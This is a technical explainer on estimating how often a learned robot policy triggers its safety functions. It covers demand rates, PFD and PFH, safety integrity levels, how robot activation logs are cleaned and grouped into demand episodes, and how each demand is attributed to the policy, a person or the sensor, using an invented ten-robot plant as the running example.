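# Estimating how often a learned robot policy triggers its safety functions, from activation logs

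## Safety functions, demands and why the demand rate matters

In safety engineering, a demand is an event or state that requires a safety function to act, such as a pressure rise that should open a valve or a person approaching a moving machine. The demand rate is the expected number of demands per hour. Engineers in process plants use it to work out how reliable a protective system has to be. A newer use is in robotics, where some robots run on learned policies, which are controllers that are trained from data and choose the robot's motions. One kind is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Nobody can tell from inspecting such a controller how often it will send an arm where it should not go, but a log of each time a safety function slowed or stopped the robot offers some evidence.

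The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) says such safety functions are needed because of fairly ordinary errors. A model that misreads an instruction or hallucinates an object could steer an arm into an operator's workspace. The survey concludes that vision-language-action models cannot serve as unconstrained controllers in industry and must work with certified safety mechanisms.

An invented plant with ten robots serves as an example. In each cell, a learned policy moves an arm, and a laser scanner monitors two zones around it. A safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the policy, reads the scanner. It slows the arm when something enters the outer zone, called the warning field, and triggers a protective stop when something enters the inner zone, called the protective field. A protective stop halts the arm for safeguarding and allows the robot to resume its program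 afterwards. The controller also halts the arm if the arm exceeds a set speed. The plant has a log of every activation over one month.

Real robot cells have a similar setup. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* includes a stop that an external protective device triggers through the robot's safety inputs. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and cells, makes the protective stop mandatory, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that sells machine-safety software. The policy is not part of the protection. ISO/IEC (2023), a draft technical report on AI and functional safety, treats the use of safety functions without AI to guard AI-controlled equipment as a separate case.

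### Demands, failures and their rates

In a robot cell, a safety function is a separate, safety-rated function that slows or stops the robot when a set condition is met. The scanner-triggered stop and the speed limit are two examples. IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety, defines each safety function in relation to a specific hazardous event, so a cell usually has several, each with its own demand rate.

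A demand counts whether or not the safety function responds to it. If the policy swings a long workpiece through the protective field while the scanner is failed, that is still a demand. The demand rate, written λ, is the expected number of demands per hour of exposure. A robot that averages three demands per 100 hours of exposure has λ = 0.03 per hour.

Turning a count into a rate requires a model of how demands arrive, usually a Poisson process, in which events occur singly and independently at a given rate. If demands arrive this way at 0.03 per hour, the chance of an eight-hour shift without any demand is e^(−0.03 × 8), or about 79%. Real logs can easily violate the independence assumption, since one dropped part may trigger several stops within a minute.

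Two further numbers describe only the safety function, not the policy. The PFD is the function's average probability of dangerous failure on demand, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act. A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails to respond to one demand in 200, on average. The PFH is the function's average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives a PFH of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for one robot's protective stop, or one dangerous failure in about 640 years of continuous operation.

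Standards sort both numbers into safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Machinery standards also use performance levels (PL), lettered a to e. By default, ISO 10218-2:2025 requires PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop.

| SIL | PFD | PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

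### From demand rate to hazard rate

Which column applies depends on the mode of operation. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, defines three modes. In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. In high-demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so a dangerous failure of the function is enough to create the hazard. An example is a control loop that holds a reactor within its safe temperature range. Low-demand functions use the PFD and continuous functions use the PFH. For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 permits either and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

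In low-demand mode the arithmetic is short. A hazardous event needs a demand and a failure to meet it, so

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD.

With one demand in ten years and a PFD of 0.02, the hazardous event happens about once in 500 years. The equation can also be used to set a requirement. Once someone decides what hazard rate is tolerable, dividing that rate by the demand rate gives the largest PFD the function may have.

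Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, work this through for a flare drum, a vessel that collects gas from parts of a plant that need to lose pressure quickly. Its outlet stays shut until the pressure reaches a set value, when a safety function made of a pressure transmitter, a logic unit and a valve must open it. If the function fails, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable frequency of the outlet staying closed when it should open is 10⁻⁴ per year. The published figures imply that the mechanical device fails one time in 100, so the safety function's required PFD is 10⁻⁴ ÷ (0.01 × demands per year).

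| Demands per year | Required PFD | Level | Longest proof-test interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 2,439 hours |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 976 hours |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 | 488 hours |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 | 244 hours |

If demands are ten times as frequent, the permitted PFD falls to a tenth, and between 10 and 20 demands a year the requirement moves up a level. The last column follows from how a PFD arises. A hidden fault remains in the function until a proof test (a test that looks for faults the function's own diagnostics miss) or a demand exposes it. On average it remains for half a test interval, so for a simple function the PFD is the dangerous failure rate times half the interval. To lower the PFD with the same hardware, the operator has to test more often. At 20 demands a year, that means testing about every ten days, or every day if the tolerable frequency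 drops to 10⁻⁵. Lundteigen and colleagues regard daily testing as unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear the equipment.

### The objection that the rate is not needed

The flare drum already receives two to five demands a year, so it's a high-demand case, and its engineers could use the PFH instead. The tolerable 10⁻⁴ per year divided by 0.01 gives 0.01 dangerous failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is in the SIL 1 band whether the drum receives 2 demands a year or 20. If the required PFH doesn't depend on the demand rate, why estimate it?

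King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, makes the case with some force. Take a function that fails dangerously 0.04 times a year and gets a proof test once a year, so that its PFD is 0.02. With 100 demands a year, demand rate × PFD gives two hazardous events a year, from a function that breaks only once in 25 years. King, a consultant at ABB, calls this a wrong calculation, since the hazardous event cannot happen more often than the function fails. The hazard rate H instead follows a curve,

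H = φ × (1 − e^(−λτ/2)),

where φ is the dangerous failure rate, λ the demand rate and τ the test interval, in matching units. While demands are rare, the curve coincides with demand rate × PFD. As they become frequent, the exponential term vanishes and H levels off at φ. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* has the same equation with the PFH in place of φ, and credits it to the technical report IEC TR 63161. A note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 contains the same ceiling.

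King concludes that analysts can disregard how often the initiating causes occur once a function is in high-demand mode. In King's flare-drum project, which had an estimated 22 demands a year, the PFD method, which includes the demand rate, required SIL 2 instead of the SIL 1 required by the PFH method. SIL 2 would have cost more to design, install and maintain.

The objection is stronger for robots than for refineries. ISO (2023) restricts ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, to high-demand and continuous modes. Almost any robot with a scanner operates in one of those modes anyway. If each robot in the invented plant caused just one demand a month, its demand rate would be twelve times the limit for low demand.

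However, this ceiling holds only if the first missed demand reveals the failure. The rupture of an overpressured drum does reveal it. In a robot cell, the arm may carry on through an occupied protective field while the person in it steps aside, and nobody notices that a stop was due. The safety function is then still failed when the next demand occurs. Under King's figures, a failure that stays hidden until the annual test would last half a year on average and let about 50 demands through. With one failure every 25 years, the long-run average is two missed demands a year, which is the figure King rejects as a hazard rate. It is the correct count of missed demands but not of ruptures, because the first rupture ends the series. Built-in diagnostics can shorten the run of missed demands, but where misses can pass unnoticed, the number of dangerous situations keeps growing with λ.

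Designers also need some idea of the demand rate to choose the mode, and so the right column of the SIL table. This is a weak reason for careful estimation, because a rough count shows whether a robot falls above or below one demand a year, and the scope of ISO 13849-1 leaves the designer no low-demand option anyway. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the dividing line "somewhat arbitrary" and argues for a single measure across low and high demand, an average PFD or a hazard rate that takes account of how often demands occur and counts each one as a test. The PFH would then serve mainly for continuous mode, and the demand rate would remain in the calculation for a scanner-triggered stop. Current machinery standards do not work this way, so for a robot builder Hokstad's argument is only a reason to keep the data.

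### Checking what the risk assessment assumed

A better reason to measure the demand rate is that the rate assumed at the design stage may have been a guess. The process industry already requires operators to check such guesses. In the 2003 text of IEC 61511-1, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009), clause 5.2.5.3 calls for procedures to assess the demand rate on each protective system "during actual operation" and so verify the assumptions behind its required integrity level. Clause 16.2.2 adds that operators must keep information on demand rates, and clause 16.2.6 that they must monitor the causes of demands. In the 2016 edition, clause 16.2.9 lists the demand rate on each function first among the things to monitor.

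These practices were already mandatory in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, whose clauses use "shall", the standard's word for an obligation. The second edition, in 2016, made the duty more specific. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) instead presents the practices as recommendations that became mandatory only in 2016.

Grone's main example is a process heater in a small refinery. The design team had assumed that low fuel-gas pressure would place a demand on the heater's safety function about once in 30 years, so it specified SIL 1. After budget cuts, a gas filter was maintained yearly instead of quarterly. The gas was dirty, the filter clogged, and operators recorded five trips in five years. An auditor noticed only because the maintenance records showed five filter replacements. Changing only the demand rate in the calculation, to one a year, raised the required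 level to SIL 3.

Grone worked for Schneider Electric, which supplies safety systems, and told the story in a trade magazine without naming the refinery, so it deserves some caution. A thirtyfold rise in demands cuts the permitted PFD by a factor of 30, which raises a SIL 1 requirement to SIL 3 only if the original permitted PFD was below 0.03, in the stricter part of the SIL 1 band. Five trips are also few events from which to estimate a rate. But the mechanism is clear even if the numbers are quite inaccurate. The equipment that placed demands on the safety function had changed, while the function itself was the same as when it was installed and had gone through every regular proof test.

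exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, from a safety consultancy, puts a size on the general problem: when real demands outrun the assumed rate, the hazard rate can exceed the tolerable limit by nearly a factor of ten although the function meets its nominal specification. Its remedy is a floor. Designers should assume no fewer than one demand in ten years, because operating experience cannot verify anything rarer. The refinery's one in 30 would have failed that test on the first day.

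This only partly carries over to a robot. The heater was at the boundary of low-demand mode, where the hazard rate is proportional to the demand rate. A robot's protective stop is triggered far more often than that, and a designer who took the default PL d may never have assumed a demand rate, which would leave nothing to check. The reply applies if the designer instead used the other route in ISO 10218-2:2025, a fuller risk assessment that can justify a different level. If that assessment assumed that the arm would rarely come near anyone, the log can be used to test that assumption.

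It is less clear whether any robot standard imposes a duty like that of IEC 61511. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. In Part 1, which addresses robot manufacturers, the chapter on risk assessment has been reduced to a single requirement, to carry out an assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The new edition sets the required reliability of safety functions by class of robot, with PL d or SIL 2 for Class II and PL b or SIL 1 for the small, slow robots of Class I. The comparison of these chapters mentions no duty to measure demands after installation, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the comparison focuses on what changed. Part 2 is more likely to contain such a duty, because its scope includes the operation and maintenance of robot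 cells (ISO, 2025). Concluding that robot standards lack the duty would require checking Part 2. A refinery would have to collect these data, but a robot operator may not be doing so.

### Test intervals and wear

In the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1, the demand rate is part of the design rules for one category of control circuit. The standard sorts circuits into categories by their structure. A Category 2 circuit has a single channel with no backup, and relies on periodic automatic tests to find faults. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the safety function fails if a demand arrives after a fault and before the next test.

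The 2015 edition of the standard therefore requires tests to happen at least 100 times as often as demands, with two exceptions. The ratio may be as low as 25 if the designer adds 10% to the calculated PFH, an increase that covers the worst case in the institute's modelling. Alternatively, the demand itself may trigger the test if the circuit detects the fault and responds before the hazardous situation arises.

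King's equation gives the share of detectable failures that are followed by a demand before a test finds them. At 100 tests per demand, λτ is 0.01 and the share is about one in 200. At 25 tests per demand, it is about one in 50. For a robot with λ = 0.03 per hour, the stricter ratio requires a test at least every 20 minutes. If a new version of the policy raises λ to 0.15 per hour, those tests come only 20 times as often as demands, and the circuit no longer satisfies either ratio, even though the safety hardware is unchanged.

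This reply to the objection is sound, but it applies only to Category 2 circuits. Many robot stops have a different structure; Doosan rates the protective stop mentioned above as Category 3. The figures also come from a superseded edition. IBF Solutions' *New EN ISO 13849-1:2023* gives 31 May 2026 as the withdrawal date of the 2015 edition, and Panel Builder US's *EN ISO 13849-1*, which relays a summary by the safety firm Pilz, lists an "optimised" definition of Category 2 among the changes. A designer should take the ratio from the current edition.

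The demand rate can also matter because of wear. The required PFH does not depend on λ, but the PFH that a device achieves may. One safety module in the guide by Hauke and colleagues has a PFH of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided that it stays within the manufacturer's maximum number of switching cycles. If every stop operates a relay in such a module, a policy that causes frequent stops can exceed that maximum, and the published PFH then no longer applies. This problem does not arise if a stop switches nothing that wears.

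### Noticing that a policy has got worse

The reasons so far concern the safety function, but for a learned policy the demand rate is most useful as a measure of the policy itself. PFD and PFH describe only the safety function, so they don't depend on how well the policy behaves. If λ rises from 0.03 to 0.3 per hour after an update, the upper bound on the hazard rate from random hardware failure stays the same, but engineers learn that the robot now needs the safety function ten times as often. The refinery's clogged filter was a fault of this kind, upstream of a safety function that worked every time.

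The demand rate affects safety as well as quality and productivity, because the PFH does not cover every way in which a guard can fail. IEC 61511-1 distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can predict, from systematic failures, which stem from errors in specification, design, installation or software and which, in the words of the 2003 text, "cannot be statistically quantified". If an integrator sized the protective field for an empty gripper and the policy now carries long parts, the scanner and the controller can both work as designed, yet the stop comes too late on every demand in which a long part leads the motion. No failure rate limits the number of these late stops. Until somebody finds the error, they happen as often as demands of that type, so their frequency is proportional to the demand rate. Reducing the demand rate therefore also reduces how often an undiscovered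 flaw in the guard can lead to a failure.

The count of demands can rise without the policy getting worse, because more people walk past the cell or the robot works longer hours. It can also fall because the scanner has stopped responding. The rate also doesn't measure severity, since a fingertip at the edge of the protective field and an arm moving at full speed toward someone's head each count as one demand. Before drawing conclusions about the policy, an analyst has to establish which log entries were caused by the policy's motion.

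## From log entries to demands caused by the policy

The invented plant's log for the month has 640 entries from ten robots: 400 speed reductions, 180 protective stops, and 60 tests, faults and emergency stops. These entries include evidence of only 40 demands on the protective stop that the policy caused. Getting from 640 entries to 40 demands takes several decisions, and an analyst who made them differently could get another number from the same log.

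### What a robot log contains

Names vary between makers, but most entries belong to one of these types.

| Entry | What it records | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | A stop made for safeguarding, with causes that depend on the maker | Possible demand |
| Safeguard stop | Universal Robots' usual name for a stop that an outside device, such as a scanner, requests | Possible demand |
| Speed reduction | A switch to slower limits, for example when someone enters the warning field | Possible demand on a different function |
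| Field violation | The scanner's own record that something entered a field | Evidence of the cause |
| Overspeed trip | An arm or wheel that exceeded its speed limit | Possible demand on the speed limit |
| Fault | A defect in the equipment, such as a loose connection | Usually dropped |
| Emergency stop | Somebody pressed the button | Kept apart and read one by one |

Universal Robots' *Primary and Secondary Interfaces* documents the data stream from the company's arms. The stream has 21 codes for safety status, including six for safeguard stops and four for emergency stops. The codes for each kind of stop differ by where the signal came from and which mode the robot was in. The stream also carries the actual and commanded position of each joint, which helps in working out what caused a stop.

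Speed reductions are harder to interpret than stops. Universal Robots treats "reduced" as a change of settings that imposes stricter limits on speed, force and other quantities, not as a safety function. The change can be triggered by an outside signal or by the arm coming within 2 cm of a boundary the integrator has defined. The same status can therefore mean that a person walked up or that the policy moved the arm to the edge of its workspace. In the invented plant, the scanner and the safety controller together slow the arm, so speed reductions there are activations of a safety function.

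Some limits act without stopping the arm. On the same robots, the joint position limit may only lower the speed, and the power limit restricts the motor current. A log that contains only stops omits every demand that a function met this way.

A plant with several makes of robot can collect their data through OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, but this can remove detail. Version 1.00 of the OPC Foundation's robotics specification requires three safety variables: the operating mode, a flag for emergency stops and a flag for protective stops. The protective stop flag is true while any enabled stop function is active. If the arm exceeds its speed limit while the scanner's stop is still active, the flag doesn't change, and a log of the flag shows one stop where two functions acted. None of the three variables records speed reductions, so the invented plant's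 400 speed reductions would not appear.

The specification also has an optional list of the individual stop functions. Each entry has a name chosen by the manufacturer and two variables, which show whether the function is currently supervising the robot and whether it has initiated a stop. A door switch, for example, may supervise the robot in automatic mode but not in manual mode. An operator who wants a separate demand rate for each function needs this list or an equivalent. An integrator should check these variables in the current release, version 1.02 of the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA for Robotics* (2025), before using them in a log.

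### One name, several causes

On mobile robots made by MiR, five functions end in a state called "protective stop". According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the robot enters this state when the scanners detect an unexpected object in the protective field, the robot exceeds its speed limits, a wheel turns too fast while the fields are muted, somebody turns the mode key, or somebody uses the manual brake release. A count of protective stops on such a robot therefore combines events with different causes, such as people in the protective field, speeding and key turns.

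After a scanner stop, the robot resumes by itself once the field has been clear for two seconds, but the other four types of stop require someone to press the restart button. If the log records restarts, an analyst can therefore separate most scanner stops from the rest, even where the log gives only their shared name.

Universal Robots uses "protective stop" in two ways. Its *Protective Stop CB3 Service Note* (2020) uses the term for a stop that the robot's own controller makes when the robot approaches a limit. Possible causes include a programming error, a collision, a loose wire and a singularity. A singularity is an arm position in which joints line up and a small tool movement can require very fast joint movement. The company's *Safety FAQ* also uses both "protective stop" and "safeguard stop" for the stop that scanners and light curtains trigger, which is closer to how Doosan Robotics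 uses "protective stop".

A high count means something different for protective stops than for safeguard stops, which include scanner stops. The service note calls any application with daily protective stops incorrectly designed and prohibits automatic resets. If that rule covered scanner stops, any cell beside a busy aisle would count as incorrectly designed, and the FAQ allows a robot to resume automatically after a safeguard stop. The invented plant's 180 stops, or 18 per robot over the month, are all scanner stops, so the service note's rule does not apply to them.

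A learned policy could also cause protective stops, which the controller triggers itself. According to the service note, abrupt stops and changes of direction put high forces on the arm and trigger these stops. A policy that issues jerky commands or steers the arm through a singularity might cause them even with nobody in the building, so they are worth counting separately.

Other makers use other names. Rainbow Robotics' *functional safety* lists "protective stop" and "hard safeguard stop" as separate functions. ABB has a "guard stop" state, which the robot enters after switching from automatic to manual mode or after something opens the motor circuit. Names can also differ between interfaces on the same robot. In *Difference in available State information between Modbus Server and RTDE Server*, a user on Universal Robots' forum found "Security Stopped" among the states on one interface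 and a set of more specific status bits on the other. Before comparing robots, an analyst has to trace each logged name back to the safety function that activated.

### Counting in four steps

1. **Drop tests and faults.** Some are easy to recognise. Universal Robots' *C209 A protective stop was triggered (for test purposes only)* describes a code that appears only in testing.

2. **Keep a separate series for each safety function.** The invented plant has three: the slowdown in the warning field, the protective stop and the speed limit.

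3. **Merge repeated triggers into demand episodes.** A demand episode is the set of log entries that stem from one underlying event. The usual rule is to merge two stops if the pause between them is shorter than a stated gap.

4. **Attribute each episode.** The choices are the policy, a person, the sensor or some combination.

Deleting faults from the log can also delete real demands. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* lists a fault in which the two safeguard-stop inputs disagree, either because they are connected wrongly or because their signals switch more than 48 milliseconds apart. A scanner switches these signals when something enters its field, so if one channel is slow, a real intrusion can be logged as a wiring fault. An analyst should compare the time of each fault with the scanner's record of field violations before deleting it.

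Emergency stops need a similar check. Universal Robots rules them out as safeguards because they depend on someone pressing a button, so they don't count as demands on the protective stop. But an operator may have pressed the button because the arm was coming towards them, perhaps after the scanner failed to respond. Suppose the plant's engineers checked all 60 tests, faults and emergency stops and found no hidden demands, leaving 580 entries.

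In the second step, the plant's engineers separate the 400 speed reductions from the 180 protective stops. The speed limit did not trip that month, so all 180 stops belong to the protective field. Adding the two series together would count some approaches twice, because a person who walks up to the arm crosses the warning field before the protective field and leaves an entry in each series. According to Universal Robots' *polyx Safety PROFIsafe*, if a signal requests reduced limits and the arm still violates them after half a second, the robot immediately cuts power to its motors. This could also leave both a speed reduction and a stop in the log for the same approach.

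With a gap of 30 seconds, the 180 stops merge into 120 episodes. In the fourth step, the engineers attribute 66 of these to passing people, 14 to the sensor and 40 to the policy.

The smaller counts don't make the larger ones useless. Each suits a different question.

| Count | What it includes | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | Every protective stop | Wear on relays and brakes |
| 120 | Every episode | Interruptions to production |
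| 106 | Episodes from people and from the policy | Checking the demand rate that a risk assessment assumed |
| 40 | Policy demands | Judging the policy |

If one person leaning into the protective field causes five stops, each stop wears the relay a little. But counting that person five times would overstate how often the policy triggers its safety functions.

### How the gap changes the count

Suppose a worker sorting parts at the edge of the protective field leans into it four times, stopping the robot each time. The pauses between stops, from the end of one to the start of the next, are 5, 12 and 70 seconds. A merging gap of 2 seconds gives four episodes, 10 seconds gives three, 30 seconds gives two, and two minutes gives one. The worker was there throughout, so the right count is arguably one, not the two that the 30-second rule gives.

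Over the whole invented log, the choice matters less than this example suggests, but it still matters.

| Gap | Episodes from 180 stops |
|---|---|
| No merging | 180 |
| 5 seconds | 149 |
| 30 seconds | 120 |
| 1 minute | 118 |
| 2 minutes | 115 |
| 10 minutes | 101 |

The count falls quickly up to 30 seconds and then changes little until two minutes. This flat stretch suggests that most repeated triggers come within 30 seconds of each other and that separate events are usually further apart. A gap in this range is therefore reasonable. If a log has no flat stretch, the analyst should report the result for a short gap and a long one.

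A long gap could merge unrelated events, but for rare events this risk is small. If demands arrive independently at 0.03 per hour, the chance that another arrives within ten minutes is 1 − e^(−0.03/6), or about 0.5%. The risk is greater at a shift change, when ten people may walk past the same cell in two minutes. Merging can also produce very long episodes. If stops come every 25 seconds for an hour, a 30-second gap joins them all into one episode, because the rule depends only on the time since the previous stop. To correct for this, analysts can cap episode length or inspect any episode longer than a few minutes.

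The restart rule also affects the count. A MiR robot waits for two seconds of clear field before it moves, so it never stops a second time if the field clears for less than that. A robot that needs a manual reset cannot stop again until someone resets it, so the pauses between its stops will tend to be longer. Two cells with the same policy, people and gap can therefore produce different numbers of episodes. Where restart rules differ, it makes sense to choose the gap separately for each type of cell.

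After a restart, a learned policy may well attempt the same movement again, because it receives almost the same camera image as before. If each attempt takes 40 seconds, a policy that fails five times to fit one long part into a box creates five episodes under a 30-second rule, although the cause never changed. If the log records when tasks begin and end, it would be better to merge all stops within one task, however long the pauses between them. The number of stops in each episode is still worth keeping, because the safety function had to work each time.

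Whichever rule the engineers use, they should settle on it before comparing two versions of a policy, because they could otherwise be tempted to choose the gap that makes the new version look better. No gap makes all events independent, since one batch of slippery parts can cause separate episodes all day. The remaining dependence matters when combining data from several robots.

### Deciding what caused a demand

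A policy demand is an episode caused by the policy's motion. Often both the arm and a person were moving, so the cause has to be tested. One option is to look at the last two seconds before the trigger and check whether the function would still have had to act if the arm had held its position, and whether it would have had to act if the person had stood still.

| If the arm had held still | If the person had stood still | Attribution |
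|---|---|---|
| Demand still occurs | No demand | The person |
| No demand | Demand still occurs | The policy |
| No demand | No demand | Both |
| Demand still occurs | Demand still occurs | Neither motion: check the sensor and what was already in the field |

When a person steps into the path of an arm that is moving correctly, the episode is a true demand because the safety function has to act. The policy does not cause it, though, because the person would enter the scanner's field around the arm even if the arm were still. The 66 episodes with passing people are of this type.

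When the policy swings the arm towards someone who is standing still, whether the log shows it depends on the cell. Suppose the protective field is fixed to the floor and the person stands just outside it. Unless the arm or the part it carries enters the field, the scanner detects nothing, however close the arm comes, and the log has no entry for the policy's bad behaviour. In other installations the field changes with the robot. A MiR robot selects its field according to its speed and state, and the invented plant's controller selects one according to which side of the cell the arm is working on. The swing then brings the protective field over a person who has not moved, the arm stops, and the engineers record a policy demand.

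The demand still counts as a policy demand even if the task required the arm to go to that side. The label identifies the cause of the demand and does not imply an error. This will seem unfair to whoever trained the policy, but otherwise reviewers would have to decide what the policy should have done, and there may be no reference path to compare with when a controller chooses its own motions. Reviewers can note separately whether the movement looked reasonable.

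When both motions were necessary, any single label is somewhat arbitrary. For an upper estimate of the policy's demand rate, the cautious choice is to count these cases as policy demands and publish the result with and without them. If ten of the plant's 66 episodes with passing people were joint cases, the count of policy demands would be between 40 and 50.

The choice of a two-second window also affects the attribution. Suppose a person walks up, waits for five seconds and then comes within the field as the arm swings over. With a two-second window, the test attributes the activation to the policy, but with a ten-second window it may attribute it to both the policy and the person. A part that the policy dropped might also roll into the field after the window has closed. Reviewers need to be able to override the test in such cases and note the reason.

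Demands that the policy failed to prevent but did not cause are harder to classify. A good policy might see someone approaching and move the arm to the far side of the cell, so that the controller switches to a smaller field before the person arrives. If a worse policy carries on and the person triggers a stop, the test above counts that stop as a joint case at most. The 66 episodes are therefore also evidence about the policy, and engineers should investigate if that number doubles after an update while foot traffic stays the same.

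All this requires more than the activation log. The status stream from Universal Robots updates ten times a second, so an arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 cm between updates. That is precise enough for most cases, but not for someone standing at the edge of a field. The stream's time stamps count microseconds since the controller started, so engineers have to align them with the clocks of the scanner and any camera. Video makes the work much easier. Ideally, two people label each episode without knowing which version of the policy was running, and the plant records how often they disagree.

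### Nuisance stops

A nuisance stop here means that the safety function acts although the condition it is supposed to detect is absent, as when sunlight reflecting off a metal part makes the scanner register an object in an empty field. Nothing required the arm to stop, so there was no demand. A stop for a passing person, however, is a true demand, even though the policy did not cause it. The invented log has 14 nuisance episodes and 66 with passing people. Combining them as 80 "false alarms" would lower the demand count for the protective stop from 106 to 40 and make it seem that the plant needs the function much less than it does.

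A stop can be a real demand even when cameras show nobody in the scanner's field. *Safety_status_bits Signal Overview*, a thread on Universal Robots' forum, describes a cell with many faults that had no apparent cause. The programmer had used a status bit that means only that the robot has stopped for safety. Cameras showed an empty field, and the cell's main controller had registered no other safety event. The reply said that a more specific bit, such as the one for a protective or safeguard stop, should be on at the same time. The thread doesn't establish what was stopping the robot. But if the arm's own controller was reacting to excessive force, an analyst who looked only at the cameras would mistake a problem with the robot's motion for a sensor error. If a learned policy were controlling the robot, the analyst would then count a demand caused by the policy as a nuisance stop.

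People also use "nuisance stop" more broadly. Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, first published on Universal Robots' blog, compares two otherwise identical robots, one that stops at a force of 1 newton and one that stops at 50. The more sensitive robot may stop for a loose cable or an accidental touch, and Brandt calls these nuisance stops. Under the definition above they are true demands, because the force exceeded the limit, even though the limit was stricter than safety required. Brandt's usage is also reasonable, but it makes the count depend on someone's judgement of which contacts matter. It is simpler to count every real violation of the limit and record the limit with the count.

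Nuisance stops are still worth counting. Brandt is concerned that they annoy people into bypassing or disabling the safety function. A bypassed function leaves no entries, so the log would show fewer stops even though the cell had become more dangerous. Some nuisance stops may also depend on the policy, for example if it has learned to hold shiny parts at an angle that reflects light into the scanner. These stops are not demands, but retraining the policy might prevent them.

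The cause of some episodes will be unclear because the video is missing or shows nothing useful. These episodes should have their own category. An upper estimate of the policy's demand rate includes them, as it does joint cases. The invented log has no such episodes, but a real log probably will.

### The field and the foot traffic

Even when every activation is attributed to the correct cause, the count does not describe the policy alone. The best illustration is *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart that does not involve learned policies. It examines how large a protective field should be, given where people actually walk.

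They installed a depth camera in a working cell at each of two companies. In both cells a laser scanner monitored a protective field and a warning field, and the robot slowed progressively as a person came closer. Software estimated each person's posture from the images, tracked their path and labelled them as working at the cell or just passing. The recording covered several shifts. The camera was not connected to the robot's controls or safety system, which was a condition of the companies' consent.

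The method then replays the recorded paths against candidate fields and counts the stops each would have caused, separately for people working at the cell and for passers-by. It tests every candidate on the same paths, so a busy shift can't make one look worse than another.

A smaller field causes fewer stops, but it also limits how fast the arm may move. The arm has to come to rest before a person who walks into the field can reach it. The smallest permissible distance R is

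R = v·t + w·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C,

where v is the speed of the fastest point on the arm, t the reaction time of the safety system, w a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a the arm's deceleration, and C an allowance for measurement error and for how far someone can reach in before the scanner detects them. The first and third terms are the distance that the arm travels before it stops, and the second is the distance that the person walks in that time. With invented values of t = 0.2 s, a = 5 m/s² and C = 0.2 m, a distance of 1.744 m permits an arm speed of 1.76 m/s, and 1.435 m permits 1.39 m/s.

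The best field minimizes the total working time lost to stops and slow movement, so the choice depends on how many people walk past. Suppose that each stop takes 20 seconds and that the smaller field requires a lower speed, which adds two minutes of lost time an hour. If the larger field causes six stops an hour and the smaller one three, the robot loses two minutes an hour with the larger field and three with the smaller. If foot traffic triples and the robot's task stays the same, the robot loses six minutes an hour with the larger field and five with the smaller, so the smaller field becomes the better choice.

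In one of the two cells, the method led to a proposal to cut the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Across both cells, productivity rose by 9% on average over the test period. Bajrami and colleagues call the values indicative, which is fair for two cells. Non-disclosure agreements kept much of the data private, and the paper includes no stop counts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer stops. The replay also assumes that people would have taken the same paths around a smaller field and a slower arm. That seems plausible for someone crossing the hall, but less so for an operator who has learned where the robot stops.

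The study is better evidence for its method than for the 9%. It shows that an engineer can hold people's movements constant and vary only the field, and it found that traffic differed noticeably between cells of similar size and equipment. The stop rate therefore belongs to the robot's behaviour, the field and the foot traffic together. For a learned policy, it helps to write the rate as a product:

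demand rate = encounters per hour × probability that an encounter becomes a demand.

An encounter is any time a person comes close enough for a demand to be possible. The number of encounters depends mainly on the building and the work schedule. The probability that an encounter leads to a demand depends on the policy and on the size and shape of the field. With five encounters an hour and a probability of 0.006, the demand rate is 0.03 per hour. If the plant moves the same robot to an aisle with 25 encounters an hour, the rate rises to 0.15. A bad policy update could produce the same increase. If a smaller field then halves the probability, the rate falls to 0.075, although the policy moves the arm as before.

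The formula is less suited to demands that can occur with no person nearby, such as a dropped part or an overspeed trip, where it makes more sense to count work cycles than encounters. The probability may also change with the number of people, for instance if the policy copes well with one person but badly with three. A plant that records encounters can still tell whether its demand rate rose because more people came near or because a larger share of approaches ended in a stop. A larger share rules out a busier aisle as the only cause, though a change to the field or in how people behave could still explain it.

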